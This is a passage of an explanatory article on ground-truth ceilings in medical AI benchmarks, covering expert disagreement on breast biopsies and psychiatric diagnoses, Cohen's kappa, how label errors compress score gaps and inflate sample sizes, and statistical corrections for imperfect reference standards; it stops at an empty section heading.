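# Ground-truth ceilings in medical AI evaluation: estimating and reporting the best score a benchmark allows

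## Reference labels, expert disagreement and what a ceiling is

Developers usually test a medical AI system by giving it cases, such as X-rays, biopsy slides or written patient histories, and counting how often its answer matches the one already on file. The answer on file often comes from a doctor or a small group of doctors, and equally qualified doctors disagree on many kinds of case. The system's score therefore depends partly on whose opinion the test counts as correct, and even the best possible system may score well below 100%. The best score that a given set of answers allows is the test's ceiling. It is also called the ground-truth ceiling, because AI researchers often call the answers "ground truth".

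### One biopsy, seven votes to six

El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked thirteen specialist breast pathologists in the UK and Ireland to judge from digital slides whether ten breast biopsies showed atypia, an abnormality that is not cancer but is associated with a higher risk of it. On the fourth biopsy, seven specialists saw atypia and six did not. Under UK screening guidelines, a woman whose biopsy shows a columnar cell lesion without atypia returns to routine screening. If the pathologist reports flat atypia, the form at issue in these biopsies, the woman has a second procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years.

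Suppose a test includes this biopsy and counts the majority's answer as correct. A system that answers "atypia" gets the point, and one that answers "no atypia" gets nothing, although six of the thirteen specialists gave the same answer. The specialists then held two meetings to discuss the slides, and nine of them voted again on this one, three for atypia and six against. The two systems' scores are now reversed, though neither the systems nor the slide changed. Possibly no specialist changed their mind either. Four of the original thirteen did not vote the second time, and if all four had favoured atypia, their absence alone would explain the new count. On the seventh biopsy, the vote went from 10–3 to 3–6, so at least three specialists must have switched sides.

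El Sheikh and colleagues chose these ten biopsies because local reviewers had already disagreed on them, so the cases show how a label can flip but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

A reference label is the answer a test counts as correct for a case. The reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up, a vote or a discussion. A majority label is the answer that more than half of a panel gives. Adjudication is discussion or arbitration that turns conflicting expert readings into one label.

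Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, equates the reference standard with what AI researchers call ground truth, but reserves the term for an accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome. Mermel argues that a study using anything weaker should claim only agreement with a comparison method, not accuracy or sensitivity. By that rule, a model that scores a point on the fourth biopsy has only agreed with some pathologists.

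Adjudication replaces several labels with one, but it doesn't always resolve the disagreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue for treating an adjudicator's decision as one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. That seems a little too strong, since discussion can settle some disputes. After their meetings, the UK and Irish specialists were unanimous on two biopsies that had split them nine to four and eleven to two, though they remained as divided as before on others. A label from a single expert also shows no sign of dispute, because nobody asked a second expert.

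### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Two people who each say "yes" to 90% of cases at random will agree on 82% of them on average. Chance-corrected measures, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, remove the agreement that such guessing would produce.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reanalyses a small veterinary example in which two examiners each judged 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 52 yes verdicts and one no verdict. The table splits their seven disagreements six to one, the only split that gives the published kappa.

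| | Examiner B: yes | Examiner B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner A: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

Raw agreement is (52 + 1) / 60, or 0.883. To find the agreement that chance would produce, take each examiner's own rate of yes and no, multiply the two yes rates, multiply the two no rates, and add:

(58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60) = 0.858

Kappa is the agreement the examiners achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

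κ = (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.18 looks very low next to 88% raw agreement. Both figures are correct. Because almost every verdict was yes, chance alone would have produced agreement on 86% of the eyes. That left only 14 percentage points for the examiners to improve on chance, and they gained fewer than three. At least one examiner said no on eight eyes, but both said no on only one of the eight. In the same analysis, rebalancing the table to 27 shared yes verdicts and 26 shared no verdicts, with the seven disagreements unchanged, left raw agreement at 88% but raised kappa to 0.77. Kappa can even fall below zero while raw agreement stays high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* demonstrates with a case in which the raters never agree on the rarer answer.

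Medical data are often lopsided in this way, since most people in a screening programme are healthy. A low kappa in such data may mean that experts cannot agree on who is ill, or only that few people are ill. Kappa alone also does not show the best score a system can get. Accuracy is a form of raw agreement (between the system and the reference labels), so a kappa of 0.18 does not mean that the highest possible accuracy is 18%.

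Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Different coefficients can give different results for the same votes. For the first round of votes on the ten biopsies, El Sheikh and colleagues report raw agreement of 64.1%, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.22 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.33. Descriptions of the values also vary. A value of 0.5 is "moderate" on the scale El Sheikh and colleagues use, but the psychiatrists who tested the DSM-5 manual, whose results appear below, called it "good".

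### How much experts disagree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), three eminent breast pathologists independently sorted 240 breast biopsy cases into four categories: benign without atypia, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. They agreed unanimously on 180 and settled the other 60 in discussion. Then 115 practising pathologists in eight US states each independently read 60 of the cases, one slide per case. Of their 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the panel's label.

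The figures vary widely around the average. The first two columns below come from Elmore and colleagues. The third gives the rate at which 49 pathologists agreed with themselves when they read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart.

| Category | Practising pathologists matching the panel's label | Panel members' own first readings matching the panel's label | Same pathologist, second reading matching the first |
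|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

When the panel's diagnosis was atypia, practising pathologists matched it less than half the time. They called 35% of the readings benign and placed 17% in a more serious category. Different pathologists agreed with each other on atypia 43% of the time, and pathologists who reread a case agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only slightly more often. Much of the disagreement therefore cannot come from rival schools of thought, because pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings.

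Of the 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia cases, for example, nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. Atypia was the panel's label and the most common answer, but it got fewer than half the votes, so a strict majority rule would have produced no label.

Elmore and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the panel's labels. In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel had initially disagreed and its final label differed from the practitioners' most common answer. Using the practitioners' answer for those 17 cases barely changed the average pathologist's score, but a system that had matched the panel on all 240 cases would fall from 100% to 93%.

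The 75.3% also depends on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test set, against 4–10% of biopsies in practice, because the researchers wanted enough difficult cases to measure. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm an estimated 92.3% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses. An overall agreement figure applies to one collection of cases, and using it for a different collection will give the wrong ceiling.

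Psychiatrists have no tissue slide to examine when they make a diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports tests, at eleven academic centres, of draft criteria for the fifth edition of the standard American manual of mental disorders. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. For major depression in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), with values from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four sites. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the pooled kappa was 0.67.

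Each of those kappas, together with the share of patients who had the diagnosis, gives the chance that a second clinician repeats the first clinician's diagnosis. If that share is p, the chance is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression and kappa was 0.25, so the second clinician confirmed the diagnosis about 52% of the time. For PTSD at the same site, 42% of patients had the diagnosis and kappa was 0.69, so the second clinician confirmed it 82% of the time.

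Part of the gap comes from patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems separately while another decides that PTSD covers all the symptoms, so they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses. Unlike in the biopsy study, the two clinicians were also not always judging the same evidence, because a patient may tell the second interviewer things the first never heard.

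### Hidden facts and spreads of opinion

Experts sometimes disagree about a question that has a definite answer. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a faint line on an X-ray is a fracture, but the bone is either broken or not, and a better or later scan could in principle settle the matter. In such cases, a reference label can be wrong. The label error rate is the share of labels that differ from the patient's true state.

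In the breast study, for example, one case was mostly DCIS but had a tiny focus of invasive cancer, which two of the three panel members missed at first. A majority vote would have labeled the case DCIS. When the panel met, they looked again, confirmed the invasion and changed the label. The initial disagreement arose because two members had overlooked a visible finding, not because the panel applied different diagnostic criteria.

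Atypia is mostly a different sort of question. Elmore and colleagues describe breast changes as a continuum on which pathologists impose boundaries, and the specialists in the UK and Ireland disagreed about the boundary itself. When cells had lost their regular orientation, some specialists took this as a sign of atypia and others as a sign against it. Staining could not settle the disagreement, because these lesions look alike under the relevant stains whether or not they are atypical. Follow-up could not settle it either, since all ten women had a second procedure that found nothing worrying and a normal mammogram afterwards. For such a case there is only a distribution of expert opinion, such as seven to six or ten to three. Asking a hundred more pathologists would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it.

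The two situations overlap. Atypia matters because it predicts cancer, and whether a woman later develops cancer is a fact, so a study could use that outcome as its reference standard and avoid the argument over boundaries. It would then be testing prediction instead of classification. Evaluators cannot assume that the experts' labels stand in for the outcome, because Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's categories predict what happens to patients any better than the other pathologists' categories do.

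Evaluators can ask a benchmark's builders what observation would show a given label to be wrong. If the builders can name one, the label is a claim about a hidden fact, and labels of that kind have an error rate even if nobody has measured it. Otherwise, label error has little meaning, and evaluators can only work with the share of experts who chose each label. Many medical test sets contain both kinds of case.

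### The ceiling and the expected expert score

The ceiling is the highest expected score any system could reach against a given set of reference labels without sharing the labellers' mistakes. In the hidden-fact situation, if 10% of the labels are wrong, a system that is right about every patient scores 90%. Another system could score higher, but only by being wrong on the same cases as the labellers, which can easily happen if it learned from labels the same people supplied. The last clause of the definition excludes such scores.

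The expected expert score is what another expert of the same kind would get against the same labels, and it is usually lower than the ceiling. Suppose the labels came from a doctor who is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a second, equally accurate doctor takes the test. If their mistakes are independent, the second doctor matches the label when both are right (81% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), and so scores 82%. A system that is always right would score 90% against the same labels.

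Where there is only a spread of opinion, a label can be a "mistake" only in the weaker sense that it depends on which expert happened to supply it. As a rough illustration, suppose the label for each of the ten biopsies came from a specialist drawn at random from the thirteen, and that those thirteen are the whole profession. A system would do best by always giving the more popular answer for each biopsy. Those answers account for 97 of the 130 readings, so the ceiling is about 75%. Another of the specialists, answering as they actually did, would score about 64%, which is the raw agreement between them. A system that scored 70% would therefore do better than the typical specialist but fall short of the ceiling.

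Published work does not always distinguish the expected expert score from the ceiling. Elangovan and colleagues calculate what a further expert should score against a majority label, which is 60% if three of five experts chose it. Data from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, fit this reasonably well. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and three others who took the test averaged 63% accuracy on findings that had split the five three to two, against 95% where the five were unanimous. The 60% is an expected expert score, and a system that reliably picked the more popular answer could exceed it on the split findings. A reader who takes 60% for the ceiling will therefore underestimate the best possible score. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, likewise write of an "agreement ceiling" when they discuss how often physicians grading AI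 answers agree with each other, which is closer to an expected expert score than to a ceiling in the sense used here.

### Tests that are too easy

A test can also leave little room for improvement because its questions are too easy, which is called saturation. A test made up only of the invasive cancers in the breast study would be nearly saturated. Its labels would be sound, but practising pathologists matched the panel on 96% of those readings, and any competent system would probably score about the same.

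A saturated test and a test limited by label disagreement look similar because strong and weak systems get nearly the same score. On a saturated test the scores cluster near 100%, and most people recognise what has happened. When label disagreement sets the limit, the scores may cluster at 75%, which is easy to mistake for a hard test on which systems could still gain 25 percentage points.

Harder questions fix saturation but tend to make a label ceiling worse, because experts often disagree about the cases they find hard. In the breast study, pathologists matched the panel on 81% of the readings they had rated as easier and 62% of those they had rated as harder. It is therefore useful to score systems separately on the cases where experts were unanimous and the cases where they split before adding difficult ones. A near-perfect score on the unanimous cases with a middling score on the split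 cases suggests that the labels are limiting the result. If a system also does badly on the unanimous cases, the problem is mainly the system.

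## How wrong labels lower scores and shrink the gap between systems

Wrong reference labels lower the scores of both perfect and weak systems, but weak systems lose less because they sometimes make the same mistake as the labeller and are marked correct. This narrows the gap between the scores of good and poor systems.

### The score formula

Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 X-rays as showing a fracture or not, and 150 of the labels are wrong. A system has a true accuracy of 80%, and its errors are independent of the labelling errors. On the 850 correctly labelled X-rays, it gives the right answer 680 times and is marked correct each time. On the 150 mislabelled ones, its 120 right answers are marked wrong, and its 30 wrong answers are marked correct because they match the wrong labels. It therefore scores 710 out of 1,000, or 71%.

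If e is the label error rate and a is the system's true accuracy, the same steps give:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The first term is the share of cases where the system and the label are both right, and the second is the share where both are wrong. A perfect system (a = 1) scores 1 − e, which is the ceiling. A system that guesses at random scores 50% whatever the error rate. Other better-than-chance systems score between these two values. The gap between any two systems' scores is the gap in their true accuracy multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks as e rises.

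| Label error rate | Ceiling | Score of a system that is 95% accurate | Score of a system that is 80% accurate | Gap | Cases needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 0.150 | 73 |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 0.135 | 92 |
| 15% | 85% | 81.5% | 71% | 0.105 | 156 |
| 30% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 0.060 | 494 |

In the bottom row, one system makes four times as many real mistakes as the other, but a reader who saw only their scores of 68% and 62% would probably think both were mediocre and about equally good.

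In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody and Huang (2023) calculated that a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would have a measured accuracy of 74% against a reference with 10% errors, unrelated to the classifier's. Their result can serve as a check on the formula, which also gives 74%.

The formula assumes two possible answers. With more, the system and the labeller can both be wrong but choose different answers, so the weaker system gets fewer points by accident. If a wrong answer matches a wrong label with probability q, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e(1 + q). For a five-option question whose four wrong answers are equally tempting, q is 1/4, and a label error rate of 15% shrinks the gap by about 19% rather than 30%. The ceiling is 1 − e in both cases.

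Evaluators rarely know e. They can estimate it from how often experts agree, although the agreement rate is not the ceiling.

### Why a smaller gap needs a larger test

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the better system still has the higher expected score. An evaluator would always identify the better system with enough cases, but the difficulty is getting enough of them.

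When two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, only the questions they answer differently affect the gap between their scores. On each of these, exactly one system matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. Wrong labels do not change the number of these questions, but they split the points more evenly between the systems. The gap therefore shrinks while its random variation stays about the same. The number of cases needed to detect the gap is inversely proportional to its square, so it grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are wrong. That factor is about 1.2 for 5% label error, 2 for 15% and 6 for 30%.

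The usual sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the gap between the scores and d is the share of cases on which the systems give different answers. If the 95% and 80% systems make their mistakes independently of each other, they differ whenever exactly one of them is right, so d = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. With perfect labels the gap is 0.15 and the study needs 73 cases. With 15% of the labels wrong, the gap is 0.105:

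n = 7.84 × (0.23 − 0.011) / 0.011 ≈ 156

An evaluator who collected 73 cases without knowing about the label errors would have roughly an even chance of detecting the difference at 15% label error and about one chance in five at 30%. If each system were tested on a separate set of cases, 15% label error would raise the requirement from 73 cases per system to 254.

The two systems in this example also differ widely in accuracy. If their true accuracies were 92% and 90%, the study would need about 3,200 cases to tell them apart with perfect labels, and about 6,600 with 15% of the labels wrong. CheXpert's evaluation set has 500. Adding cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error that wrong labels cause. A 95% accurate system tested against labels with a 15% error rate will approach a score of 81.5% as the test grows.

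In published results, this distortion usually appears as a finding of "no significant difference" between AI systems or between a system and doctors. Elangovan and colleagues, for example, compared Google's Gemini 3 model with three radiologists at spotting medical devices, such as tubes, in CheXpert X-rays. On the 345 X-rays where the five labelling radiologists were unanimous, the three radiologists being tested were 98% accurate and the model 72%. On the 50 X-rays where the labellers had split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to five. Disputed labels are probably not the whole reason, because X-rays that divide radiologists are also harder to read, and 50 is a small sample. But a study made up mostly of such X-rays would have made the model look about as good as a radiologist.

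### Rare diseases

A single error rate is too crude when few people are ill, because even a low rate of false alarms among the healthy can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, 5% of whom have the disease. The reference standard correctly labels 90% of the ill (its sensitivity) and 95% of the healthy (its specificity).

| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy | Total |
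|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Truly healthy | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

More than half of the people labelled ill are healthy. A perfect detector flags the 500 people who are ill, but only 450 of them are among the 925 labelled ill, so its apparent sensitivity is 450/925, or 49%. Its apparent specificity is 9,025/9,075, or 99.4%. The detector misses no cases, but a reader would conclude from its apparent sensitivity that it misses half of them. All 475 apparent misses are healthy people whom the reference standard wrongly labelled ill.

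A perfect detector's apparent sensitivity is the share of people labelled ill who really are ill, and that share depends on how common the disease is. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, the same detector would have an apparent sensitivity of 95% against the same reference standard.

Wrong labels also lower the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that the labels count as ill. F1 is popular for rare conditions because it ignores the many easy negatives. The perfect detector's apparent precision is 450/500, or 90%, and its apparent F1 is 0.63 instead of 1. A weaker detector that finds 80% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy has a true F1 of 0.58 and an apparent F1 of 0.43. The wrong labels therefore shrink the F1 gap between the two detectors from 0.42 to about 0.2, and the sensitivity gap from 20 points to seven.

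F1 also falls as a condition becomes rarer, even when the labels are correct. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that an expert who matches the majority label 90% of the time gets an F1 of 0.90 when half of the cases are positive and 0.15 when 1% are. F1 scores from different test sets therefore can't be compared unless each is reported with the condition's prevalence.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied errors in labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' written reports, a cheap way to label very large collections. They simulated testing a perfect model on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom were ill. When the specificity of the labels fell from 100% to 90%, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity fell from 100% to about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% for a label specificity of 95%,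 but that would produce 69%.) When 90% of patients were ill, labels that missed a tenth of the ill patients lowered the model's apparent specificity to about 53%.

They also simulated a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity. At 10% prevalence, every simulated result understated the model's sensitivity once label specificity dropped below 95%. For a rare disease, then, it helps to remove false positives from the labels before looking for missed cases.

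Excellent specificity alongside disappointing sensitivity in a published study is a sign of wrong labels, particularly if several unrelated systems show the same pattern, or if a system did well in the laboratory but badly in a screening programme where the disease is rarer. Even a few label errors can cause this. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.2% of the labels in a Chinese eye-screening programme were wrong and that correcting them raised the measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%.

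### Systems that repeat the labellers' mistakes

All of this assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Let s be the share of cases on which the system and the label are both wrong. For a yes-or-no task, with no assumption about independence:

score = a − e + 2s

If the system's mistakes are independent of the label errors, s is e(1 − a), which gives the earlier formula. If they overlap more than that, the score is higher. It exceeds the ceiling of 1 − e when s is greater than (1 − a)/2, that is, when more than half of the system's mistakes fall on mislabelled cases.

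In an extreme case, if 15% of the labels are wrong and a system makes exactly the same errors, it scores 100% although its true accuracy is 85%. A system that was right about every patient would score 85% on the same test.

Foody and Huang compared the two situations for their 80% accurate classifier, with 10% of cases truly positive and 10% of the labels wrong. In the last column, every wrong label is on a case the classifier also gets wrong. The F1 scores and some of the other figures follow from the counts they give.

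| | True value | Label errors independent | Label errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

They also considered a classifier with 50% accuracy and a reference with 30% errors, all of which the classifier also makes. By the formula above, that classifier would score 80%, while a perfect one would score 70%. Random guessing would not achieve this, because its errors would be unrelated to those in the reference.

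Some errors overlap because certain patients are hard to diagnose. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, consider independent errors the less common situation in medicine, because the new test and the reference both tend to miss patients with mild or early disease. In one of their examples, 27 of 212 patients with severe coughs had whooping cough. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference, found eight of the 27. PCR, a newer genetic test, found ten, so its true sensitivity was 37%. But PCR found five of the eight patients whom culture found, so its sensitivity measured against culture appeared to be 62.5%.

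Even a modest correlation between a test's errors and the reference's can inflate the test's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects only half of the ill and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if their errors correlate at 0.4 among the ill.

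A model can also learn the labellers' mistakes directly from its training labels and score higher as a result. Suppose the radiologists who label a collection of chest X-rays habitually mistake old scars for nodules. A model trained on their labels learns to call scars nodules. When it is tested on new patients from the same collection, labelled by the same radiologists, it earns a point each time it repeats the mistake. Keeping training patients out of the test set, the standard precaution, doesn't prevent this. The model can learn only consistent mistakes, because nothing in an image predicts when a tired reader will click the wrong button.

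*AlleNoise* (2024), a large text-classification benchmark from outside medicine, compares labeling mistakes that arose in real use with artificial ones at the same rate of 15%. When both the training and validation labels contained the real mistakes, a model scored almost as high as one trained and validated on clean labels. But on correct labels it was less accurate than models trained on any of the artificial kinds of mistake, so its high validation score was misleading.

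The medical evidence is less clear-cut. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from an AI model trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the collection's labels. Accuracy measured against labels from a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory, since a student who followed the AI in missing a diseased knee would earn a point if the collection's label had missed it too. The panel found disease in five of the 25 knees that the collection labelled healthy, and overturned none of the 25 it labelled diseased.

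But the panel's members agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale), and they could not classify 23 of the 50 X-rays as healthy or diseased, so the second comparison uses only the other 27. With a sample that small, a gain can lose statistical significance without shrinking much. The experiment shows that the choice of labels can change a study's conclusion, but not that the collection's labels were the wrong ones.

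Sometimes the system being tested helps to set the labels it is scored against. The veterinary study *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* labelled each finding normal or abnormal by the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI product under test, according to a commentary on the study. Kohn and colleagues call this incorporation bias, and they also use the term when the experts who set the label had seen the test result. In a study of heart failure, for instance, an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray was the best clinical predictor of the diagnosis, but the cardiologists who made the diagnosis had looked at the X-ray.

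The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference often distorts the difference between two tests only a little, but distorts it strongly when only one test's errors correlate with the reference's. The same imbalance arises when an outside system, or a doctor from another hospital, is compared with a model trained on labels from the benchmark's own labellers. If 15% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, an outside system that is 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes scores 78%, while a model trained on the labellers' work that is 85% accurate and shares half of its mistakes with the labels scores 85%.

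Label errors that are independent of the models' mistakes can change the expected gaps between models but never reverse their expected ranking in this way, so a reversal is a useful clue that the two are related. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an example from general image recognition. Researchers removed correctly labelled images from two well-known test sets, so that the mislabelled ones made up a growing share. As that share grew, models changed places in the ranking, and the more powerful ones were no longer reliably better than simpler ones.

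Other signs in published work are a score above the estimated ceiling and a score that falls when evaluators compare the same answers with labels from different readers or a biopsy. Rechecking only the cases where the system and the labels disagree is worthwhile but not enough, because it finds wrong labels that lowered the system's score and misses those that match the system's own errors. In *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, reviewers rechecked 134 cases in which a model had apparently reported a recurrence that never happened. Only 38 were errors by the model, and the other causes included mistakes in the registry that supplied the labels.

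### Corrections from the diagnostic-test literature

Medical statisticians worked on these problems for laboratory tests well before evaluators of medical AI ran into them. If the mistakes are independent and the label error rate is known, the score formula runs backwards:

a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting a score of 81.5% for 15% label error recovers the true accuracy of 95%, but the result is sensitive to the estimate of e. With an estimate of 10%, the same score gives 89%, and with 20% it gives 102.5%. A result above 100% means that the estimate of e is too high, that the system shares some of the labellers' mistakes, or that the test is small enough for chance to explain it.

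Sensitivity and specificity need a correction that treats the ill and the healthy separately. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that first recover the true number of ill patients from the number labelled ill. In the screening example above, where 925 of 10,000 people were labelled ill, this gives (925 × 0.95 + 9,075 × 0.95 − 9,075) / 0.85 = 500, the true number. The 0.85 is the reference's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, known as Youden's index. When a reference is equally accurate on the ill and the healthy, Youden's index is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrinks the gap between systems.

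Such corrections can change a clinical judgement. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV that compared a cell-sample test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The test appeared to catch 65% of cases. But biopsy has a sensitivity of only about 74% and a specificity of 91%, and correcting for this raised the figure to 89% with a method by Staquet and colleagues and lowered it to 50% with one by Brenner. In simulations where the test and the reference standard made errors independently, Staquet's method recovered the true values and Brenner's did not. Staquet's method could still produce impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill, a serious limitation for screening. Both methods failed when the errors were clearly correlated.

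The reference's own accuracy is often a guess, and a test's estimated accuracy can depend heavily on that guess. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) estimated how well specialists could read emergency patients' brain-wave recordings without knowing the patients' medical background, using readings made with full information as the reference. Their method allowed for both an imperfect reference and disagreement among specialists. The estimated specificity of the uninformed readings was 64% if the informed readings were assumed to be perfect, but 81% if the informed readings were assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

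When the accuracy of the reference is unknown, researchers can use latent class analysis. They apply several tests to the same patients and infer the accuracy of each one, including the reference, from the pattern of agreement. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* describes its use on five tests for the gut infection campylobacter in 623 patient samples. The analysis indicated that bacterial culture, the usual reference, missed a fair number of infections, and that using it as the reference had understated the sensitivity and specificity of every newer test. Latent class models depend on assumptions about which errors are related. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns that they can overstate accuracy when those assumptions are wrong, and treats the labels it infers this way as a statistical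 construct, not verified truth.

An evaluator can calculate the best and worst scores the labels allow without assuming how often the model and the labels make the same mistakes. Chavoshi and colleagues did this by making the two sets of mistakes overlap as much as possible, and then as little as possible. If 10% of patients have the disease, the labels have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the model has 95% sensitivity and specificity, the model's apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

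A range that wide supports few conclusions, but knowing the direction of the error can be enough. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of whether plain X-rays can reveal a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The neurosurgeons whose diagnosis served as the reference had used the X-rays to reach it, which should have made the X-rays look more accurate than they were. Even so, the X-rays' sensitivity was inadequate. The study's conclusion that a normal X-ray can't rule out a faulty shunt holds despite this flaw, because a fairer test would only have made the X-rays look worse.

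## Why agreement between two experts is not the limit

A system can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. On yes-or-no questions, the agreement rate between two experts is normally the lowest value the ceiling can take. Many evaluators instead treat this rate as the best score a system can reach. They reason that if two radiologists give the same answer on 75% of X-rays, no system can match a radiologist more often than that. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, for example, is that agreement between annotators (the people who label the data) "approximates an upper bound" for a classifier.

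### Systems that beat the supposed limit

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that a system cannot score higher than the agreement between annotators. They quote six language-processing papers that make this claim, some by prominent researchers, and none cites a source. A professional literature-search service could not find one either. The service found six papers, four of them biomedical, describing 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Some of these systems picked out medical terms in clinical notes, and one identified heart attacks from health records. Across the 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84.

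These papers can't show how often systems beat the agreement rate, because the service searched for such cases and discarded the rest. Some of the comparisons are also uneven, because researchers usually compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa. On a yes-or-no task, kappa can be far lower than raw agreement, as it was for the two examiners who judged 60 eyes. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero and F1 and kappa coincide.

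A system also has an advantage when it is scored against a consensus, because a consensus is easier to match than a single rater. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an automated image judge with four human annotators. The judge's kappa with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the average of 0.53 between two humans. Its kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than for any pair of humans. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can rate scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4% of ratings, while two human raters came within one point of each other on 71.5%. The paper cautions against reading this difference as superhuman performance.

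A fair comparison sets the system's agreement with individual experts against those experts' agreement with one another. *ReticularNet* makes this comparison for software that outlines a type of deposit on retinal images. The outlines of three of the four ophthalmologists overlapped significantly more with the software's than with those of the other ophthalmologists. The overlap was poor in every case, though, and between pairs of ophthalmologists it was about 0.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, and a language model agreed with them on 95.7%.

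### A simulation with two annotators

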